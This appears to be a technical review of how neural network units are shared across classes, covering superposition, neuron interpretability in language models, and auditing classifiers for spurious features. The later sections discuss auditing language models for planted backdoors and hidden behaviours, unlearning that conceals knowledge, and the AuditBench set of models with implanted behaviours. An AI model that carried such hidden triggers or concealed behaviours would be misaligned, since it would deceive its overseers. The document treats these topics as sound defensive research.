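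The selectivity experiments come closest to testing whether the default amount of sharing is best, because they change it gradually in both directions, but selectivity doesn't measure reuse. A better experiment would directly reward or penalize units for separating class pairs that have no class in common. It could compute a smooth version of the separation score for each unit and class pair, and use a shared threshold when applying the reward or penalty. The total separation per layer would have to stay roughly constant so that the network couldn't respond by making all its units weaker. If accuracy fell whether sharing was rewarded or penalized, that would suggest ordinary training already finds a useful amount of sharing. If accuracy stayed flat, the amount of reuse in a trained network would reflect the training method more than what the task requires.

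## Single neurons in large language models

A language model is also a classifier, because it takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens makes about five billion class pairs, so a neuron could be reused across far more pairs than in any image dataset. In 2026 researchers argued over the more basic question of whether a single neuron is the right unit to count.

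The neurons in question are the hidden units of a transformer's feedforward blocks, also called MLP blocks. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream, a running sum that all later layers read. The output layer turns the final sum into token scores. Leaving aside later layers and some rescaling, a neuron changes the score gap between tokens a and b by

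h × v · (u_a − u_b)

where h is the neuron's activation, v its output vector, and u_a the output layer's weights for token a. This is the same idea as multiplying a penultimate unit's activation by the difference between its two output weights. But in many recent models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Researchers often treat these two signs, or poles, as separate units.

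### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a feature, meaning some property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in the space of activations. If there are more features than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, but the network can make them nearly so. This causes some interference, because a feature that is present also produces a weak signal for others. The interference is low if the features are sparse, so that few are present at once.

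In one experiment, a network had to pass five features through two hidden units and recover them. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When they were rare, it stored more than two. Five directions spread evenly around a circle form a pentagon, and if each direction stands for a class, the two units have these activations:

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
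|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a class, the network multiplies the activations by that class's row, adds the products, subtracts 0.31 and applies a ReLU. An input of class A then gives 0.69 for A and 0 for every other class.

Unit 1 is positive for A, B and E and negative for C and D. Its sign separates six of the ten class pairs, including the disjoint pairs A–C and B–D, so it passes the strict test for reuse. But A, B and E need not have anything in common. Swapping two classes on the pentagon would change the grouping, and the network would work just as well. Rotating the pentagon would have the same effect, because these hidden units have no activation function to give them a special role, which is what the rotation test is designed to detect.

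The unit separates the classes with or without superposition, but superposition removes any reason to expect the grouping to extend to other classes. A unit that separates animals from vehicles should group horses with cats and dogs, but if a unit's classes ended up together by accident, we can't use them to predict where it will place horses.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In one, the features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons. For example, after a random rotation of a layer of one-class units, each unit responds to several classes even though the layer has no more features than dimensions.

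### The cat-face and car-front neuron

A well-known polysemantic neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If it doesn't respond to dogs or boats, it separates two pairs that share no classes, cat–dog and car–boat, but it doesn't separate cats from cars. It would then be a reused unit, regardless of why it responds to both cats and cars.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata himself, misread the classic examples of superposition. He had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers originally thought later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata says none of them do.

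Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the mixture arbitrary. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and found that the neurons that were hardest to interpret had expanded from their initial patterns to neighbouring ones.

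Cat faces and car fronts have similar layouts, with two round shapes above a wider one, so a detector for one could plausibly have grown to cover the other. But people can find a resemblance between almost any two things after the fact. Tracking how that neuron's responses developed during training would give much better evidence.

Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret after some ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data. The more useful result for reuse is that, across versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for coarser concepts. One neuron might cover many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Both neurons are easy to interpret and have "one main job", but if ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are cars, the general one separates about ten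 times as many class pairs.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%. Both the models and the tools changed between the two estimates, and the newer figure depends on what counts as one function and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata treats his new estimate as a rough indication.

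### How many neurons a prediction needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many feedforward blocks, called experts. Keeping the 320 strongest of the chosen experts' 4,096 activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

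This is sparsity per token, which differs from concentration. In a layer of ten units that each detect one class, each image needs only one unit, or 10% of the layer, but the separation between classes is spread equally over all ten. The set of 320 neurons can likewise change from token to token, so most of the layer may be used across many tokens.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the earlier neurons that drove them and the later ones that used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that mattered far more than any other. Research agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text. This comparison is easy, because the description "mentions Colorado" would do well even for a neuron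 that fires only for Colorado's ski resorts. In a harder test, simulating the strong activations from the description alone reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

The sparsity figure came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models. It held the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Gemma 3 the share fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number per token still rose about twentyfold:

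| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This evidence is consistent with most neurons having one function, but it suggests that a short list of neurons would not account for everything a large model does with a token.

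A second finding in that study matters more for measuring breadth. Neurons inside experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. A neuron that receives only a few kinds of token has few opportunities to respond to anything else. The study did not include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

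*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a broader objection. Descriptions that work on familiar text may fail on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and people most need to predict a model's behaviour in those cases. This doesn't refute the results on ordinary text, but it is a good reason to specify the inputs when describing a neuron's breadth.

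### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can look more mixed when judged by its inputs than by its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is involved in two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron activates for both hacking and scripture, but it adds "John" in both cases.

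If the classes are next tokens, this apparently polysemantic neuron is close to a one-class unit. If it affected only the token "John" in a vocabulary of 100,000, it would help separate 99,999 class pairs, but all of them would include "John". A neuron's response to unrelated inputs is therefore not evidence that it is reused across disjoint class pairs.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a good test because a neuron's output vector is fixed. If the vector mixed "John" with the names of colours, the neuron would add both whenever it fired with the same sign. But a neuron can affect many classes without mixing unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron that raises the score of every Spanish word adds one concept and affects thousands of classes.

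They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to that fact.

### Circuits and transcoders

The experiment closest to measuring reliance by class pair is in Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", and measured the gap between the scores of "have" and "has". They estimated each neuron's effect on the gap and kept those with the largest effects as a circuit. Every other neuron was then fixed at its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is

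(gap with only the circuit working − gap with nothing working) / (normal gap − gap with nothing working)

About 200 neurons were enough for a faithfulness close to 1. Fixing those 200 and leaving the rest alone removed nearly all of the gap. The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

Two hundred neurons is far fewer than the 286,000 per token in the largest Gemma model, but the smaller set only has to preserve the gap between two forms of a verb, while the larger one has to preserve almost everything the model predicts. The small circuit shows that one kind of distinction is concentrated in a few neurons. To measure reuse, one would compare the have–has circuit with circuits for disjoint pairs of tokens, first is–are, which also depends on grammatical number, and then an unrelated pair such as red–blue.

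These circuits were as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express activations as a larger set of features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the output of the whole MLP block instead of its neurons. Using the neurons' activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This agrees with the results of rotating image classifiers, because the block's output mixes all the neurons together.

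Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied another kind of replacement, the transcoder, which is a network that learns to imitate an MLP block with only a few features active at a time. Across 13 transcoders, many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the later layers of the largest Gemma model they tested, such features made up 37% of all features and 83% of all feature activations. Only these features reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different starting point.

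The copies are not exact. In the layer where Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this, a typical feature of this kind fired about a third as often as its neuron. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but the neuron looked much more mixed over its full range. This affects separation scores. Suppose a neuron averages 10 for class A, 1 for B and C, and 0 for D, with very little noise. Judged by its strongest activations, it is an A detector, which would separate three of the six pairs. But it also separates B and C from D, which makes five. The extra two matter only if the network uses such weak differences, and the 2.9% result suggests that it mostly doesn't.

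A neuron can have an almost perfect AUC for a rare phrase, measured against ordinary text, even if it also responds to many other things. In the same study, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons detected 1,500 two-word phrases with an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that most activated each selected neuron contained the right phrase close to 0% of the time, compared with 76% for transcoder features. INVERT's version of the AUC, described earlier, has the same weakness with rare concepts.

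Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still assume superposition in neurons, with each neuron contributing to several features depending on context. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream instead, where the need for compression is greater. The two views are partly compatible. In OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code model, 147,456 neurons all write to a residual stream of only 2,240 numbers, so their output vectors have to overlap even if each neuron contributes to only one feature.

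### Shared neurons for programming constructs

That code model is the subject of Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, which measures how far different classes share neurons. The classes are 169 elements of the Python language, such as the for loop, the if statement and the built-in function len. For each construct, Wilam generated three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains the construct in its normal role, such as a working for loop.
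- Set B contains the same token in another role, such as the word "for" inside a comment.
- Set C is ordinary code, which shows how much each neuron usually varies.

A neuron's score for the construct is the average over A minus the average over B of

(x − μ₀) / σ₀

where x is its activation at the construct's first token, and μ₀ and σ₀ are its mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position. A score of 2 means that the neuron responds to the role by two of its ordinary standard deviations more than to the token alone. The 5% of neurons with the largest scores, 7,373 in all, are the construct's carriers.

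The overlap of two constructs is the share of carriers they have in common. Two random sets would overlap by 0.05. Wilam also generated every A and B set twice, with different names and surrounding code, to see how well a construct's carriers overlap with themselves:

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two random sets | 0.05 |
| "for" in a loop and in a comprehension (a compact way to build a list) | 0.25–0.27 |
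| "if" in a statement and in an expression | 0.27 |
| Indented for loops and unindented ones | 0.49 |
| The for loop, from two sets of prompts | 0.87 |

An overlap of 0.25 means about 1,840 shared neurons, compared with 369 expected by chance. The indented and unindented loops have the same function, but the model receives them as two different tokens, and they share only half of their carriers. So neither the word alone nor its role alone determines which neurons are carriers.

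Wilam compared all 14,196 pairs of constructs and grouped the constructs that overlapped most. The groups matched categories such as exceptions, warnings, built-in functions and comprehensions, but not broader grammatical divisions such as statements versus expressions. Across categories, the highest overlaps were between constructs that do similar things, with 0.20 for the delete statement and the function delattr, and 0.09 for "global" and the function globals. Arbitrary packing doesn't easily explain these results, because it wouldn't tend to group exceptions together.

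Some neurons were carriers for many constructs. Each of the 169 carrier sets contains 5% of the neurons, so the average neuron belongs to 8.45 sets. Among the neurons that belonged to the most sets, up to 25% were carriers for the for loop, five times the overall rate. If the for loop is typical, those neurons are carriers for about a quarter of all constructs, or 42. If the sets were random and independent, even a neuron three standard deviations above average would belong to only 17.

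If each neuron were on for the constructs it carries and off for the others, a neuron with eight constructs would separate 8 × 161 = 1,288 pairs, a breadth of 9%, and one with 42 would separate 5,334, or 38%. This conversion requires caution. Like Dixit and colleagues' similarity between digits, Wilam's overlap compares the neurons for two classes rather than for two class pairs, so a neuron that responds equally to for loops and while loops raises the overlap without helping to tell them apart. Counting only carriers can also miss neurons that separate classes well. A neuron that fires for the token "for" in any role has the same average on A and B, so it scores 0, although it distinguishes "for" from "while" perfectly.

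Every construct also gets exactly 7,373 carriers, however many neurons respond to it, so the size of the sets doesn't measure concentration. Wilam measures concentration as the share of a profile's sum of squares that comes from its largest 5% of entries. This share was about two-thirds for a typical construct and 0.51 for the for loop. In an untrained copy of the network, the for loop's share was 0.39, so a good part of its concentration exists before any learning.

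The carriers do affect predictions. Wilam set them to zero for 16 constructs and measured the loss at positions where Python's grammar determines the next token. At the end of pretraining, the median loss rose by 0.40 nats more than after removing random sets of the same size, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of the right token by about a third. The loss rose by more than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs. Because this tests thousands of neurons at a time, it can't show whether the widely shared ones affect predictions more than the others.

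Wilam's checks also measured how much the results depend on the dataset. Changing the mixture of names, lengths and surrounding code changed a construct's profile by a median of 2.3 times as much as redrawing the prompts from the same mixture. Using coarser baselines for ordinary behaviour reduced the median overlap with the original carriers to between 0.73 and 0.87. These results cover only one programming language and one model.

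### What carries over to ordinary classifiers

Several of the methods can be applied to class pairs, but the percentages can't, because they depend on judgments about text, on the model and often on ignoring weak activations, and none of them is a share of class pairs.

The ceiling is the easiest to borrow. For two class pairs in an image classifier, one can split the test images in half, find the top units for each pair in each half, and measure how much each pair's two sets overlap. Without this ceiling, noise in the selection of units would look like a lack of reuse. The overlap between the two class pairs can then be placed on a scale from chance to the ceiling. Using Wilam's numbers, the overlap between the two uses of "for" is about a quarter of the way from chance to the ceiling, since (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.87 − 0.05) = 0.24.

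Wilam's recordings could also supply the missing measurement. They include each prompt's activations for 31 constructs, which make 465 class pairs and 94,395 combinations of two disjoint pairs. Scoring neurons directly on those pairs would produce the table needed for ordinary classifiers. The untrained network would be an essential baseline, because different tokens are easy to tell apart without training.

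Having many more units than classes doesn't rule out superposition in a small classifier. A layer of 512 units has no need to pack ten classes together, but packing them does unusually little harm when each image has a single label, because two classes never occur at once. In the pentagon, an input that belonged to both B and E would give activations of 0.62 and 0, and the network would classify it as A. Such collisions happen all the time in language models because many features are present at once.

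To test whether units group classes arbitrarily, one can train the network without one class, such as horses, predict from a unit's other classes whether horses will activate it, and then check. If the predictions do no better than chance across many units and classes, the units still separate disjoint pairs, but their groupings don't reflect anything the classes share.

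## What shared units mean for auditing a classifier

Auditing a classifier means checking whether it relies on features that will still predict the class outside the test set. A network that recognizes ducks by the water around them, for example, might do well on the test set but fail on a photo of a duck on a lawn. Inspecting hidden units is one way to find such faults, but how much an auditor learns from each unit depends on how the network shares units across class pairs.

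A layer can separate ten classes using only four units in a dense binary code. An auditor who understands those four units can explain the network's choice for any of the 45 class pairs. But if a unit that divides the classes five against five responds to something irrelevant, such as the type of camera, the fault affects 25 pairs and all ten classes. A ten-class layer could instead resemble the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, where roughly 239 of the 512 filters separate the average pair. Inspecting five of the filters that separate cats from dogs would then cover about 2% of them, and removing a faulty one would leave about 238.

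Redundancy can protect a network from a faulty unit or make the fault harder to remove, depending on what the redundant units respond to. Suppose 30 units separate ducks from hens. If all 30 respond to water, inspecting any one of them reveals that the network relies on water, but removing that unit changes little because the other 29 respond to water too. If ten respond to water, ten to bills and ten to feet, an auditor who inspects two units at random has a 44% chance of finding no water unit, but removing all ten water units leaves 20 that can still separate the birds.

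### Human judgments of single units

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to judge the most important penultimate units for 232 ImageNet classes. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately altered images, because people find the units of such networks easier to interpret. For each class, they ranked the network's 2,048 penultimate units by

importance = (average activation on images that the network assigns to the class) × (output weight to the class)

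and kept the top five. Five online workers then judged each of the 1,160 combinations of unit and class, using the images of that class that activated the unit most and heatmaps of where it responded. A unit was "core" for the class if most workers said that it focused on the object itself, and "spurious" if they said that it focused on the background or a separate object.

The workers judged 160 combinations (14%) to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For space bars, miniskirts and seat belts, all five units were spurious. These rates may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi chose classes with especially high or low accuracy. Spurious units were also more common in fourth and fifth place than in the first three, so checking more units per class would probably have revealed more of them.

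Several units were spurious for more than one class. The numbers in brackets show how many percentage points of accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost when Singla and Feizi added noise to the parts of the image that activated the unit:

| Unit | Classes for which it was spurious |
|---|---|
| 925 | drake (42), hippopotamus (28), black swan (5), American coot (3), red-breasted merganser (3) |
| 961 | sandbar (60), projectile (23), missile (14) |
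| 1556 | ringlet butterfly (37), jacamar (22), bittern (11) |
| 1541 | titi monkey (31), junco (9) |
| 895 | wok (46), soup bowl (46) |
| 516 | lakeside (32), dock (15) |

Unit 925 probably responds to water, which surrounds all five animals in many photographs. An auditor who works out what the unit does therefore learns something about at least five classes. The network had more units than combinations, so it did not have to share this one. If the 160 spurious labels had been assigned to the 2,048 units at random, the chance that any unit would get five was about 1 in 20,000.

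Each unit must still be judged core or spurious separately for each class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, point out that *Salient ImageNet* labels some units core for some classes and spurious for others. They attribute this to the network having only 2,048 units for 1,000 classes. With five units listed for each class, the average unit would appear in more than two classes' lists. More simply, labels can also differ because the same feature can be part of one class's object but not another's. A jet of water is arguably part of a fountain but not of a fireboat, so a unit that detects it perfectly could be core for fountains and spurious for fireboats.

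The accuracy losses in the table vary just as much between classes. Unit 925 was the most important unit for both hippopotamuses and mergansers, but noise in its regions lowered accuracy by 28 points for hippopotamuses and 3 for mergansers. Each class had 65 test images, so 3 points is two images. A unit's importance for a class therefore doesn't show how much accuracy depends on the cue, or which class pairs depend on it. Units 925 and 341 were both spurious for drakes and for mergansers, so they may help separate either duck from land birds without helping to tell the two ducks apart.

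The noise test has two weaknesses as evidence about units. It measures how much one network relies on a visual cue that a unit in a different network detected, so it isn't an ablation. Background regions also tend to be larger than parts of an animal, so they received more noise. When Singla and Feizi raised the noise on core regions to make the totals similar, accuracy on drakes still depended more on the background, but accuracy on some other classes did not. For house finches, noise on a core region now lowered accuracy by 60 points, up from 3 at the original level, while noise on a spurious region lowered it by 25 in both cases.

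### Near-copies among the top units

Neuhaus and colleagues found that examining only the top five units for a class can miss a fault because the units are too alike. For hummingbirds, the top five units in Singla and Feizi's network responded to similar images, and none showed that the network also relied on bird feeders.

To avoid listing near-duplicate units separately, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of units. For each class, they multiplied every penultimate activation by its output weight to that class, which gives each unit's contribution to the class score. They then ran a principal component analysis on these contributions across the class's training images to find independent directions along which the images vary. A group of near-duplicates tends to appear as one direction. One component for hummingbirds picked out images with feeders.

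A person then examined ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, taking about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes. An expanded version of *Salient ImageNet* had listed 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but Neuhaus and colleagues counted only "harmful" features, which are enough on their own to make the classifier predict the class.

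Tests on real photographs confirmed this. Four different networks labelled pictures of bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, which are also an ImageNet class, but the feeder affected the label more than the bee did. The same faults appeared in networks with different units, so they must come largely from the training images. An auditor who finds a spurious cue in one network therefore has good reason to look for it in others trained on the same data.

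### Correcting one class at a time

Removing a shared unit to fix one class can damage others. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, avoids this by leaving the units alone. If αₗ is the contribution of component l to the score of class k, the corrected score is

new score for k = old score for k − Σ max(αₗ, 0)

where the sum runs over the components that people judged spurious for that class. A feeder can then no longer raise the hummingbird score, but every other class keeps its original score. With 1,000 classes, the correction can change the score gap for only the 999 pairs that include hummingbirds. Ablating a shared unit could also affect pairs that don't include hummingbirds.

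To test SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the class. They measured how well the network's probability for the class separated these photographs from real examples, using the AUC. A network that ignored the spurious features would score close to 1:

| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
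|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on a larger dataset | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The correction did little harm but repaired only part of the problem, especially in networks other than the one used to find the components. It also lacks the main advantage of shared units. If a classifier relies on water to recognize five classes, each class needs its own correction, whereas changing the shared unit would affect all five at once.

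### Removing a class by pruning channels

Class unlearning makes a trained network forget one of its classes, and it can be done by editing the units themselves. *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for networks trained jointly by many devices that keep their data private. The method removes the channels (convolutional filters) most specific to the unwanted class, then retrains the network on the other classes.

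To choose the channels, they adapted TF-IDF, a score from text search. A word says a lot about a document if it is frequent there and rare in other documents. In the adapted version, channels take the place of words and classes take the place of documents:

TF = (channel's average activation for the unwanted class) / (sum of these averages over all channels in the layer)

IDF = log((1 + K) / (1 + m))

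K is the number of classes, and m is the number of classes for which the channel is at least as active as the layer's average channel. The score is TF × IDF, so a channel scores highly if it is very active for the unwanted class and for few others. For ten classes, using natural logarithms:

| Classes that activate the channel (m) | IDF | Pairs separated if on/off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 9 |
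| 3 | 1.01 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A channel shared by five of ten classes needs 2.8 times the activation of a one-class channel to get the same score. This penalty for sharing is weaker when there are more classes. With 100 classes, a channel shared by ten needs only 1.8 times the activation, so pruning can easily remove channels that nine other classes also use.

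Wang and colleagues removed the last class from eight networks on each of two datasets, pruning the top 5% to 15% of channels:

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted class, before pruning | 88–94% | 44–60% |
| Unwanted class, after pruning | 0% | 0% |
| Other classes, before pruning | 83–85% | 50–54% |
| Other classes, after pruning | 11–22% | 1–5% |
| Other classes, after retraining | 86–90% | 57–60% |

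Pruning destroyed nearly all of the networks' ability to classify images. With nine classes left, a network that gives the same answer to every image scores 11.1%, and two of the CIFAR-10 networks scored exactly that. An accuracy of 0% on the unwanted class therefore doesn't show that pruning removed that class selectively.

Shared channels could explain the damage, but so could pruning many layers at once, since errors in early layers affect every later layer. Tzach and colleagues removed about 150 of 512 filters at random from a single layer without much loss. Wang and colleagues compared their method with full retraining and with adding noise to the weights. Pruning the same number of channels at random in each layer would show how much of the damage came from the choice of channels.

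Retraining repaired the damage about eight to eleven times faster than training a new CIFAR-10 network from scratch, and it brought accuracy on each class to within 0.6 points of the new network's. But the remaining channels may have taken on new roles during retraining, so an auditor's earlier labels for them may no longer apply.

### Neurons as audit tools in language models

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons are useful for safety work on open-weight language models. They selected neurons by what activates each one and what it adds to the model's output, without training a detector. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That gap would be expected if the signal is spread over many neurons,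 because a trained classifier can combine them all. The neurons steered model behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Looking at outputs as well as inputs matters for an audit. As Shone and Dunlap note, the automated description of when the "John" neuron activates doesn't mention John, so an auditor who searched the descriptions for the name would miss the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. The models had planted faults, such as backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Finetuning reused functions that the neurons had from pretraining, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This reuse makes an audit easier, because a description of a neuron written before finetuning remains useful afterwards. But it also makes repair riskier, because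 switching off a neuron to remove the new behaviour could disrupt its original function.

Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. An image classifier that scores 0% on a forgotten class could likewise retain information about that class, so accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a repair. Wang and colleagues checked for one kind of leftover information by trying to infer whether particular images had been in the original training set. The success rate differed from that for a fully retrained network by less than one percentage point, but this doesn't test whether the remaining units still separate the forgotten class from others.

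Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, which a network learns gradually from varied data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that finetuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated text, and that these changes reveal the subject. Mixing pretraining text into the finetuning data largely removes the traces. A method that finds planted faults may therefore do worse on natural ones.

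### An audit routine

For an image classifier, these findings suggest the following routine for the penultimate layer:

1. Measure reuse. Score every unit on every class pair, using held-out images, and group units whose activations are nearly the same.
2. Rank the groups by the number of classes at stake. A simple count is the number of classes for which a group contains one of the five most important units.
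3. Have people judge each high-ranking group separately for every class at stake, looking at images from all of those classes.
4. Ablate each suspicious group as a whole, and compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.
5. Report the change in accuracy for each class and the pairs of classes that the network newly confuses. Do the same after any repair.

Step 2 counts classes instead of class pairs because a narrow unit's pairs can include every class. With ten classes, a cat unit separates cats from the other nine, so counting the classes in its pairs would make it look as important as a unit used for every class. An auditor should also give more weight to classes for which mistakes are serious, because a narrow unit could be the only thing separating a dangerous skin lesion from a harmless one.

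Researchers have tested several of these steps separately. Studies by Singla and Feizi and by Neuhaus and colleagues showed that people can judge hundreds of combinations of features and classes at a reasonable cost. Networks like Cammarata's improved InceptionV1, whose last-layer neurons are nearly all easy to interpret, could make step 3 easier. Zhou and colleagues tested ablation, mostly one unit at a time, and reported losses for each class and a baseline of random directions.

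The ranking in step 2 and the routine as a whole are untested proposals. One test would be to add a faint mark to some training images from several unrelated classes, train a classifier, and see whether auditors using the routine find the mark sooner than auditors who inspect the most class-selective units first. The marked images should be a small part of ordinary training, so that the fault doesn't leave unusually clear traces. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours. Researchers could use it to test a version of the routine that ranks neurons by how many different behaviours they affect.
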